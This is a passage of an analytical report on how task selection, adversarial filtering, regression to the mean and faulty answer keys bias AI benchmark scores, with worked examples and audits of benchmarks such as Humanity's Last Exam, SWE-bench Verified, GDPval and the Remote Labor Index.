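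Some benchmarks sampled from real work favor self-contained tasks, meaning those whose brief and files hold everything needed to complete them. GDPval leaves out tasks that involve communication between people or a lot of tacit knowledge, which is what experienced staff know but nobody has written down. The Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork, open-ended contracts and work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring. SWE-bench Lite, an official selection of 300 tasks from SWE-bench, gives some idea of how selecting self-contained tasks affects scores. Jimenez and colleagues chose its tasks to be more self-contained and to focus on bug fixes. All six models they compared scored higher on it than on the full set, with Claude 2 scoring 3.0% on Lite and 2.0% on the full set.

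Benchmarks leave out some work because it doesn't fit their grading method. Mazeika and colleagues excluded improving a website's position in search results because the effect takes time to appear. They also excluded desktop and mobile apps because the evaluators view everything in a web browser. SWE-bench can't include a fix that came without tests. GDPval can accept almost any kind of file because experts judge the results, but this makes grading slow and expensive.

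The last requirement, permission to share the material, favours public and harmless work. GDPval excludes tasks that need personal data or proprietary software. The Remote Labor Index dropped most legal categories for privacy reasons. SWE-bench uses only open-source projects, so it contains none of the private code that most software engineers work on.

A hypothetical accounts office shows how large an effect one of these filters can have. The office handles 1,000 jobs a month, and a benchmark builder drops every job that requires the accountant to consult a colleague. For simplicity, a model's success in this example depends only on the type of job, not on whether the accountant has to consult a colleague.

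| Type of job | All jobs | Jobs that need no colleague | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 500 | 450 | 80% |
| Tax returns | 300 | 180 | 50% |
| Disputes with the tax office | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 | |

Disputes fall from 20% of the jobs to 3%, and bookkeeping rises from 50% to 69%. The model would succeed on 57% of all the jobs, but it scores 70% on those that remain, even though nobody used a model to choose them. If jobs that need a colleague were also harder for the model than others of the same type, the gap would be wider.

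Someone who knows the office's true mix of jobs can partly correct the score by weighting each type by its real share: 0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 57%. This works because the model does equally well with and without a colleague, and because a few disputes are left. If the filter had removed all 200 disputes, there would be no score for that type to weight. A forecaster could similarly weight GDPval's occupations by total pay.

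Filters of this sort can also lower scores. GDPval's flag for five-minute tasks and the Remote Labor Index's exclusion of writing probably did so by removing work that models do well.

### Random draws and typical cases

A random sample of all tasks contains unusual ones in about the same proportion as real work does. If one tax return in 20 arrives with half its papers missing, a random sample of 200 will include about ten such returns. Asking experts for typical cases instead covers the main kinds of work well, but an accountant asked for a typical return will probably not choose one with missing papers.

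GDPval consists of typical cases. Experts gave its tasks an average rating of 4.4 out of 5 for how representative they were. A high rating means that people in the occupation recognise the task as their sort of work, but it doesn't measure what share of their work is like it. Coverage also looks more complete for broad categories of work than for specific tasks. The 220 public tasks involve 26 of O*NET's 41 broad work activities, such as analysing information, but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted, or 14%.

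The Remote Labor Index is also a collection of chosen cases, although most of its projects were originally real jobs. It combines what Bean and colleagues call targeted sampling, where the builder maps out a range of tasks and deliberately picks from across it, with convenience sampling, where the builder takes what is readily available. Scale AI's claim that the projects represent "a true distribution" of self-contained paid tasks is too strong, because the random sample of Upwork jobs served only to check length and cost.

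SWE-bench doesn't quite fit either description, because Jimenez and colleagues kept every pull request that met their rules. Bean and colleagues call this criterion sampling and found it in 46.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed. The result is a nearly complete collection of one narrow kind of work, namely documented and tested changes to 12 projects.

SWE-bench Verified began with 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench. Because the draw was random, OpenAI could use it to estimate that 77.8% of all SWE-bench tasks take less than an hour, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point by Miller's formula. The final 500 tasks are close to a random sample of those that passed the human check, but they don't represent SWE-bench as a whole because few of its long tasks passed.

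*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that researchers who don't sample at random discuss how far their conclusions generalise. Miller's formula gives a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points for a score of 47.6% on GDPval's 220 public tasks. This standard error doesn't account for any difference between the tasks the experts chose to write and the rest of the work in their occupations.

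## Why first scores are low and the next ones jump

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that fails a task once may solve it on the next attempt. A filter based on one run therefore selects both tasks the model cannot do and some it can do but happened to get wrong. On a second run, the model gets some of the second group right, and its score rises even though the model hasn't changed.

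Recent models often fail by chance. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, tested four models eight times on each of 25 tasks. Of the 100 pairs of model and task, the model succeeded every time in 15, never in 24, and some of the time in the other 61. *Blind Spots* (2026) gives a similar result for command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a strong model, solved 72.8% of one set of tasks on an average attempt and 92% at least once in 32 attempts. About 70% of its failed attempts were therefore on tasks that it solved at least once.

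### The selection formula

Suppose a model solves item i with probability pᵢ on every attempt, and its attempts are independent. It then fails the item k times in a row with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, which is also the chance that a filter with k attempts keeps the item. The chance that the item survives and the model then solves it on the next attempt is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Averaging both quantities over all candidate items and dividing the second by the first gives the model's expected score on the items that remain:

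score after k failures = E[ p(1 − p)ᵏ ] / E[ (1 − p)ᵏ ],

where E stands for the average over the candidates.

With a single attempt, the formula simplifies to m − Var(p) / (1 − m), where m is the model's score on all candidates and Var(p) is the variance of its success probability across items. The drop in score therefore depends on how much that probability varies. If the model has a 50% chance of solving each item, the variance is zero, and the filter discards half the items without changing the score. If it always solves half of the items and never solves the rest, the variance is 0.25 and the score falls from 50% to zero.

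For several attempts, we need to know how p is distributed. A common assumption is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a / (a + b). *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), for example, uses it to model how many problems a model solves as it gets more attempts. The density of the Beta distribution is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Multiplying it by (1 − p)ᵏ just adds k to b, so the average on the remaining items is

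a / (a + b + k).

With a = b = 0.5, most items are either nearly certain successes or nearly certain failures. The average score across all items is 50%, but it drops to 25% if we keep only items with one failed attempt, 17% with two and about 8% with five. With a = b = 5, most items are close to a coin toss, and the average again starts at 50% but falls only to 45% after one failure and 33% after five.

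Published results for repeated attempts offer a check. If pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, its success rate after k failures is

( pass@(k+1) − pass@k ) / ( 1 − pass@k ).

*UniCode* (2025), a set of programming problems, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini solved 66.1%, 73.6%, 77.4%, 79.8%, 81.4% and 82.5% of the problems within one to six attempts. On its next attempt, the model therefore solved only 22% of the problems it had failed once, 14% of those it had failed twice and 6% of those it had failed five times. A Beta distribution fitted to the first two shares alone (a ≈ 0.33, b ≈ 0.17) predicts very similar rates, 13% after two failures and 6% after five. The fit is worse for later attempts, because o4-mini solved nothing new on its ninth and tenth while the Beta curve keeps rising.

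The ordinary Beta curve is a poor fit for weak models on hard problems. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 competition mathematics problems. Many of the success probabilities were close to zero, and to fit them the researchers had to end the curve at a value such as 1% or 10% instead of 100%. Filtering barely affects a model like that. If its average is 2% and it has no more than a 10% chance on any item, keeping only the items it fails on one attempt lowers its score by less than 0.2 percentage points. Large drops occur in models that could already solve much of the original set.

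Statisticians call the recovery on the second attempt regression to the mean. It also works in the other direction, because the model at the top of a leaderboard is usually there partly through luck, so its score overstates its ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measures this overstatement by picking the top model on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it again on the other half.

### A worked example with 1,000 tasks

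For example, a benchmark builder has 600 easy, 300 medium and 100 hard tasks, an old model and its successor. The builder runs the old model once on the tasks and keeps the ones it fails.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Old model's success rate | 95% | 50% | 5% | 72.5% |
| New model's success rate | 99% | 80% | 20% | 85.4% |
| Tasks left after one failure by the old model | 30 | 150 | 95 | 275 |
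| Of these, the old model solves on a rerun | 28.5 | 75 | 4.75 | 108 (39%) |
| Of these, the new model solves | 29.7 | 120 | 19 | 169 (61%) |

The filter cuts easy tasks from 60% of the set to 11% and raises hard ones from 10% to 35%. The old model scored 0% on the remaining tasks during screening but scores 39% on a rerun. Its successor scores 61%.

A forecaster who had only the 0% and the 61% would greatly overestimate the improvement from one model to the next. Of those 61 points, 39 are regression to the mean. The other 22 come from the new model being better, but its lead on the full set is only 13 points. Filtering adds the other 9 because it lowers the old model's expected score by 33 points and the new one's by only 24. If the new model solves an item with probability q, its expected score on the filtered set is E[ q(1 − p)ᵏ ] / E[ (1 − p)ᵏ ]. When k = 1, filtering lowers the new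 model's expected score by Cov(p, q) / (1 − m), where the covariance measures how much the same items tend to be easy for both models.

Comparing the scores in logits removes most of the remaining distortion here. If the comparison uses the old model's rerun, the new model is 0.80 logits ahead on the full set and 0.89 ahead on the filtered one. A stricter filter distorts the comparison more. If the builder keeps only tasks that the old model fails five times in a row, about 87 remain, almost all of them hard. On these, the old model scores 10% on a rerun and the new one scores 26%, a gap of 1.2 logits.

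The 61% depends on an assumption that the two models' failures are independent within each class. In other words, the new model is as likely to solve a medium task that the old one failed as a medium task that the old one solved. This is probably too generous for models from the same developer, which tend to find the same tasks difficult. At the extreme, all 146 tasks that the new model fails would be among the old model's 275 failures, and the new model would score 47%. If instead the two models' failures overlapped as little as the numbers allow, it would score 73%. (They have to overlap somewhat, because the new model fails 80 hard tasks and the old one solved only five.)

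The old model's 39% depends on a similar assumption, that it is equally likely to solve every task in a class. If it reliably solves half of the medium tasks and never solves the other half, the 150 that remain are all from the second half, and its rerun score falls to 12%.

### A jump with almost no improvement behind it

*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) reports an experiment in which nearly all of a first jump seems to have come from screening. Schröder trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict what short Lua programs would print. The test used 889 programs that the model had failed on all four attempts before training. On another run, still before training, it got 12 of them right (1.3%). After one round of training, four separately trained versions got between 92 and 131 right (10% to 15%).

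Schröder then drew a new exam of 2,340 programs without regard to the model's answers. The same round of training raised the average on the new exam from 8.3% to 8.7%, and two further rounds raised it to 13.8% and then 16.7%. The new exam covers 78 kinds of program and the old one 25, so they sample somewhat different populations, but Schröder also attributes most of the first gain on the old exam to selection.

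Selection could explain the jump even though the untrained model itself recovered so little. On the exam, that model gave a single answer, choosing the most likely word at each step, so it mostly repeated its old mistakes. Retraining changes which items a model gets right, even when it is no better on average. Schröder retrained some versions on the same data with a different random seed. One such pair disagreed on 144 items of the new exam, with one version right on 87 of them and the other on 57. If an exam contains only the first model's failures, that model has almost no correct answers for its successor to lose, so nearly every change in which items are correct is a gain.

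This complicates the advice to compare a new model with a rerun of the old one, because a rerun with the same settings can give too low a baseline, as it did here. Scores from models of similar ability that were not used in the screening are a useful second baseline.

### The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues published scores for eight models with Humanity's Last Exam, four of which had screened its questions:

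| Model | Helped to screen the questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | no | 8.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort (text questions only) | no | 13.4% |

"Humanity's Last Exam" describes the low scores as partly intended, and attributes the screening models' non-zero scores to randomness in their answers. A model can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another, and on multiple-choice questions it can do worse than chance during screening and then score higher later. This is regression to the mean, although the paper doesn't use the term.

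Humanity's Last Exam also warns that small rises near zero are "not strongly indicative of progress". The multiple-choice questions explain this better than sampling error does, because with 2,500 questions the standard error at these scores is only about 0.3 to 0.5 points. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam and have at least five options each. A model that guessed at random on all of them and got everything else wrong could score up to 4.8%, more than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro did. A new model could therefore score 4.8% where an older one scored 2.7% without knowing anything more, because nobody had used the new model's wrong guesses to choose the questions.

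o3-mini's score is harder to interpret. It got 13.4% on the text questions, while o1 got 7.8%. But o1 had been on the screening panel, and as probably the strongest model there, it would have caused many of the rejections. Some of the gap likely comes from that screening, but the release scores alone don't show how much.

### Which models lose most

Filtering would not change model rankings if it lowered every model's score by the same amount. In 2021, Phang and colleagues tested whether it does by filtering MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning, Cosmos QA and Social IQa, with each of their 18 models in turn. The models had been trained on unfiltered data.

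Filtering MNLI with the strongest screening model left every score below 45%, where guessing would get 33%. Scores fell less on the two multiple-choice datasets, perhaps because the models had been further from saturation there to begin with. The models' rankings depended on which model did the screening, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. Every model fell several places when it had done the screening itself, except the weakest ones, which had no room to fall and did not rise either.

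Phang and colleagues suggest that the rankings were unstable either because filtered sets are unreliable for comparing models or because the scores were too close to chance. When 18 models all score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can reorder them. (The filtered sets also contained more items on which human annotators had disagreed.) Neither explanation accounts for why the screening models' scores fell further than the others'. The models in the study were small by today's standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and each filter used only one of them.

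In November 2026, Li proved that a model's own vote on a panel of several models can never raise its score on the items the panel keeps, as long as the same answers are used for voting and scoring. Suppose a panel of four keeps an item if fewer than two members solve it. The fourth member's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three has solved the item. The panel then keeps the item if the fourth member fails it, which counts against that member, and removes it if the fourth member solves it, so that member gets no credit.

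To measure the penalty, Li drew random panels from archived results of real models and replaced one member at a time with an outsider. On BigCodeBench, a member of an eight-model panel lost 4.07 percentage points through its own vote, and a member of a 96-model panel lost 0.39. On MMLU, the loss was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. Large panels therefore remove most of the penalty, but benchmark builders seldom use that many models.

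Much of the penalty disappears when panel members are scored on new answers. Li had panels of eight models vote on one version of the BigCodeBench prompts, then scored the members on their answers to a differently worded version. Their loss fell from 4.05 points to 1.24, so roughly a third of the penalty carries over to new answers, and the rest comes from chance or the wording of the prompt. Models outside the panel can also lose a little. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, models from that family that were not on the panel scored 0.66 points lower than they would have with a more varied panel.

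Li's results also support the second explanation for the unstable rankings. Li compared scores on the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro retained with scores on all of MMLU, for five of the original screening models and 70 unrelated ones. Of the 2,775 pairs of models, 261 changed order, while random selections of questions reordered between 16 and 39. But most of these changes were among models that scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Among models that scored at least 30% on the retained questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than random selection would produce. Li could establish individual reversals with confidence only after adding models derived from the screening models. In all 36 of those reversals, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2, which had supplied four of MMLU-Pro's eight screening models.

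These runs include many older models. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) used more recent ones to select open research questions in biomedicine. Three open-weight models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) tried each question with search tools, and the hardest subset contains the questions that all three failed. Since nobody knows the answers yet, a model grades each response against a checklist, which covers, for instance, whether the response states what is uncertain. Other models from the same families passed on about 17% of the subset, while Gemini-3-Pro, Opus-4.7 and GPT-5.5 passed on between 29% and 60%. These three frontier models are probably also stronger in general, so the gap reflects both their ability and the advantage of being unrelated to the screening models.

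A test made of hard items can still rank models well. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025), a test set selected for difficulty separated models better than a random one, and its ranking was closer to the ranking on the whole collection. This is compatible with the results on MNLI if the models still score well above chance on the hard items. An item that every model solves doesn't help rank them, so replacing it with a harder one helps until most of the models are guessing.

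### Why comparisons with people are biased too

Many builders want questions that people can answer and models can't, and they often select for both. Selecting only for questions that the screening model fails already widens the gap between people and that model, as the spreadsheet jobs showed. The 1,000 tasks show that it also widens the gap between people and models that weren't used for screening. Suppose experts solve 90% of the easy tasks, 80% of the medium ones and 70% of the hard ones. They would score 85% overall, almost the same as the new model. On the 275 tasks that the old model failed, however, experts would score 78% and the new model 61%, because the new model tends to struggle with the same classes of task as the old one, while the experts' success varies much less from class to class.

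Suppose the builder also asks one expert to try each task and keeps only those the expert solves. About 214 tasks remain. If the paper reports the answers used for screening, people score 100% and the old model 0%. On a fresh attempt, other experts would score 78%, the old model 42% and the new model 64%. In this example, the extra condition hardly affects how well new experts do, but it inflates the human baseline when builders calculate that baseline from the same answers they used to select the tasks.

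GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of graduate-level science questions, was selected using only human answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts scored 65% on the full GPQA set of 448 questions. Diamond consists of the 198 that two experts both answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. Those two experts would score 100% on Diamond by construction, and a third would probably score between 65% and 100%. This rule also widens the gap between experts and non-experts, who averaged 34% on the full set. HellaSwag's builders used both model and human answers, choosing wrong endings that fooled BERT and then replacing those that people found convincing.

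Phan and colleagues take the low scores on Humanity's Last Exam as evidence of a significant gap between models and the "expert human frontier". Contributors had to submit questions that the screening models did badly on, each with a detailed solution, so part of this gap comes from how the questions were selected. The exam also compares each model with nearly a thousand specialists, each answering their own questions, rather than with any one person. Few people could answer both the published sample question about a small bone in a hummingbird's tail and the one about the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew.

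## Wrong and ambiguous items

The worked examples so far assumed that every answer key was right, but some are wrong. A filter tends to keep items with wrong keys, so even a few of them in the original pool can make up a large share of the finished test.

Suppose a builder has 1,000 candidate items, of which 30 (3%) have a wrong key. The screening model solves 85% of the 970 sound items and never happens to give the wrong answer in the key. It fails about 145 sound items and all 30 faulty ones, so about 17% of the items that remain are faulty. A later model that answered every sound item correctly would score only 83%. A stronger screening model makes this worse, because it leaves fewer sound items:

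| Screening model solves | Sound items left | Faulty items left | Faulty share | Highest honest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% of sound items | 145.5 | 30 | 17% | 83% |
| 95% | 48.5 | 30 | 38% | 62% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 30 | 76% | 24% |

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, writes the relation as

θ = πc / f,

where π is the share of faulty items among the candidates, c is the share of those faulty items that pass the filter, f is the share of all items that pass, and θ is the faulty share of what remains. In the first row this gives 3% × 1 / 17.55%, or 17%.

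The table sets c to 1. That is a reasonable guess for short-answer questions, since a model will rarely arrive at the same wrong answer as the key, but it is too high for some tests. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, Guo found that a typical classifier was marked wrong on only about half of the mislabelled images, because it gave the official, wrong label for the rest. With c at one half, the 17% in the first row falls to 9%.

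### A measurement on ImageNet

People have relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could filter the images and count the wrong labels among those that remained. By the more recent relabelling, 11.1% of all the labels are wrong. Among the images that an older classifier, ResNet-50, gets wrong, the figure is 28%. When Guo kept only the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 1,892 were left, and 61% of those had a wrong label. Each time the number of remaining images halved, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4.

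Only 11% of the images that all 66 classifiers misclassified showed a single object with a correct label, which is the kind of image a benchmark builder hopes to find. Many of the others had correct labels but showed several objects. Guo also ranked the images by the classifiers' confidence in the official label, a common way to look for label errors. Among the same number of images with the lowest confidence, 58% had wrong labels, so the strict filter found errors about as well as a method designed for it.

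### Items on which people disagree

For text, the best evidence comes from filtering experiments by Phang and colleagues. Five people had labelled each item in the validation sets of MNLI and SNLI, and an item was included only if at least three of them agreed on its label. The stronger the screening model, the less the annotators agreed on the items it kept. They agreed closely on the items removed in the first round, whichever model did the screening.

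Phang and colleagues offer three explanations for this and can't tell which is right. The remaining items may be difficult, so that careless people get them wrong. They may be ambiguous, with more than one defensible label, or the official label may be wrong. The difference matters to a forecaster because better models can improve on difficult items but not on mislabeled ones. On ambiguous items, a model can improve only by guessing which label most of the five people chose. Phang and colleagues suggest scoring models on ambiguous items by how well they predict the full spread of human answers.

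### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam combined a strict filter with reviewers who did not have to verify every solution, so one would expect a fair number of faults. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of its paper published in *Nature*, reports how the organisers estimated the number. They recruited students from leading US universities to solve 200 of the questions in full, removed or revised questions with problems like those the students found, and then repeated the check on another 200. Experts still disagreed with the official answer on an estimated 15.4% of the public set.

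Other estimates are higher. The research organisation FutureHouse argued in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. The organisers replied that a review of biology, chemistry and health questions by several experts gave about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. They add that some questions draw on the question writer's own laboratory experience, which is a fair objection to the audit but also means that nobody else can easily confirm those answers.

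*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal reviewers made the final decision. They passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and another expert chose between them or combined them, producing 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 are labelled uncertain.

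The review doesn't show that nearly three quarters of the exam is faulty, because reviewers passed a question only when they had positive evidence that it was sound, and some repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The change in scores is a better measure of how much the faults mattered. Models scored roughly 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version overall, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, dividing the first gain by the second implies that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that could affect a score.

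Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, and some of them are on the team that builds the Qwen models, which compete with the other models they tested. The results don't obviously favour Qwen, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points overall and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5. A more serious concern is that models helped to propose the repairs, which could have biased the new answers towards those that models tend to give. Grok 4.1 went from 8% to 43% on the repaired questions, although it scores only 29% on the whole verified set. This may reflect that bias, or many of the repaired questions may have been fairly easy and passed the filter only because the key was wrong. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

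Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely examined 99 of the physics questions and found that 16 had a wrong or unphysical reference answer. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, looked only at the 98 physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt. Physicists attributed the failures to a defective question or answer in 86 cases, to the grading in 4 and to the model in 8.

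Those 86 are 43% of the 202 physics questions in the study, far above Yeadon's 16%, partly because Ansari and colleagues also counted ambiguous questions and missing assumptions, whereas Yeadon's figure covers only bad reference answers. After they removed the 86 questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But removing questions only from among a model's failures raises its score whether or not the questions are faulty. If the model had scored zero on all 86, removing them would have raised the same 47.3% average to 82%. Nobody audited the faulty questions on which the model happened to match the reference answer, so those stayed in. Selecting questions by the model's results therefore probably makes the corrected score somewhat too high, just as adversarial filtering makes scores too low.

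### Expert review, and faults in unfiltered tests

Defenders of filtering can reply that people can check the items a filter selects. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, but human annotators then selected clear images of single objects. An annotator who labelled a sample of 200 images for Guo without seeing any model's answers found 10% wrong labels, about the same as in ImageNet. The annotator couldn't decide on 60 of the images, so the true figure could be a good deal higher. Similarly, annotators disagree less often about AdVQA, a set of questions about images that people wrote to fool models, than about the ordinary set it was modelled on. AdVQA's creators had removed the questions that annotators judged invalid.

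Review is not always this effective. The ImageNet-Hard paper reports removing 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimates that 14.7% of the remaining images were still mislabeled. Guo, who could check only the half that came from ImageNet, found no correct label among the accepted answers for 32% of those images. The two estimates used different methods and covered different images, but the gap suggests that an audit by a benchmark's creators can miss many wrong labels.

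Tests built without a filter also contain faults. Ansari and colleagues audited three physics tests based mainly on existing exercises and exams, again looking at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol always failed. Only 4 of the 152 failures were the model's fault. Most of the others came from automatic graders that rejected correct answers written in a different form from the answer key. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P / (3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6 P / 18. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that label noise accounted for more than half of model failures on most of the older benchmarks it examined, although some real failures remained.

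An unfiltered benchmark may contain only a few faulty items, which barely affect scores at first. As models solve the sound items, the faulty ones make up a growing share of the unsolved items. The unsolved part of a nearly saturated benchmark is in effect a filtered benchmark, screened by the latest models.

### What remained unsolved in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a clear example, even though its tasks came from real software projects and three developers had checked each one. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the slowdown came from the models or the tasks.

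OpenAI took the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault that one of them reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation and rejected other correct solutions. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions.
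- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. A model that failed all of them and scored 80.9% would have solved 97% of the sound tasks. However, models sometimes pass faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning drew on knowledge of the software's later release notes. If a model at 80.9% had also passed 31 faulty tasks, it would have solved only about 89% of the sound ones. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, which may contain faults as well.

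OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best score on its 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were impossible to pass, no model could have scored much above 70%. Some faults make tasks easier to pass. Human reviewers found that the tests for 9.4% of the tasks check too little and let incomplete work pass. Subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100% can therefore give a ceiling that is too low.

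### Checking a plateau

Before treating a plateau as a limit of the models, a forecaster can audit a random sample of the items that the best models still fail. Experts should solve each item before they see the key, and at least two should look at it, since a single reviewer tends to flag more. If a model scores s and a share q of its failures are on faulty items, then

highest honest score = 1 − q(1 − s).

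Suppose scores have stalled at 80% and 30 of 50 sampled failures are on faulty items, so that q is 60%. The ceiling is then 88%, with a sampling standard error of about 1.4 points. The model is solving 80 / 88, or 91%, of the sound items, and its failures on sound items account for 8 of the missing 20 points. If only 5 of the 50 items were faulty, the ceiling would be 98%, and the plateau would be much better evidence that the models had stopped improving at this kind of task.

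This calculation assumes the model's answers marked correct really are correct, so the experts should audit some of those too. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, Guo first added the correct labels to the accepted answers, and the best model's score rose by 8 points. When Guo also stopped accepting the wrong labels and left out images with no correct label, the gain shrank to 1 point, because the model had often got credit for matching a wrong label.

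If experts are too expensive for a random sample of any size, statistical screening can at least identify suspect items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags them with a method that estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty on a common scale. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Screening helps find errors to repair, but the flagged items are not a random sample of the failures, so their error rate can't serve as q.

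## Whether a sample of real work stands for the job

A benchmark of real work can misrepresent the job it comes from even when every answer key is right. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both sample paid work, but they give the same model very different scores. People often treat naturally sampled benchmarks as the fair measure, and Scale AI says it chose freelance work for the Remote Labor Index because it gives "the clearest possible view of what AI agents can actually do". If that held for paid work in general, the two benchmarks should give similar scores.

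### Scores from release to late 2026

When GDPval was released in 2025, the best model won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, put the best score at 74% in February 2026, with GPT-5.2 Pro winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects at release in October 2025, and the record had risen to 4.2% by February.

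The gap is clearest in the results for GPT-5.2, which scored 71% on GDPval at a very high reasoning setting. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the model scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index then rose quickly. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported a best score of 16.1% in July 2026, achieved by Claude Fable 5. This figure covered 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, its score would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's own page gives 15.8%, which corresponds to 38 of 240 projects.

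In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, against about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Hinchcliffe, 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff*). OpenAI gave no GDPval result for Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026), so there is no official GDPval figure to compare with Astra's Remote Labor Index score.

Some of the rise in Remote Labor Index scores may come from a better test setup rather than better models. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026, an agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second "critic" agent that sent weak work back for revision. The spending limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. More time and software can't explain the whole rise, because the testers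 had already extended both when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%. Running an old agent in the new setup would show how much of the rise came from the models.

### Why two samples of paid work disagree

The two benchmarks mostly require different kinds of output. GDPval's tasks are largely research and writing, and the results are usually text or Microsoft Office files. The Remote Labor Index left out writing and kept projects whose results a grader can see or hear, so it is weighted towards multimedia and includes 72 file types. One project called for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of them. Another called for an arrangement of a song for specific instruments.

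Models are generally weaker at such work than at text. The agents also lacked some of the usual tools, because Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktop they were given, so they had to use free alternatives.

Project length probably doesn't explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks either, because it makes so little difference within the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham give an average of 29 hours for the Remote Labor Index and 7 hours for GDPval. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long the freelancer had taken, agents did no worse on the longer ones. Current agents can't yet transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours.

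The standard of acceptance can't easily explain the gap, because the Remote Labor Index has the looser standard for how a deliverable looks. A project with many parts gives the agent more ways to fail. An agent with an independent 80% chance of getting each of the six earbud items right would get all six right only 26% of the time. But projects with more parts probably also take people longer, and the longer projects did not have lower success rates.

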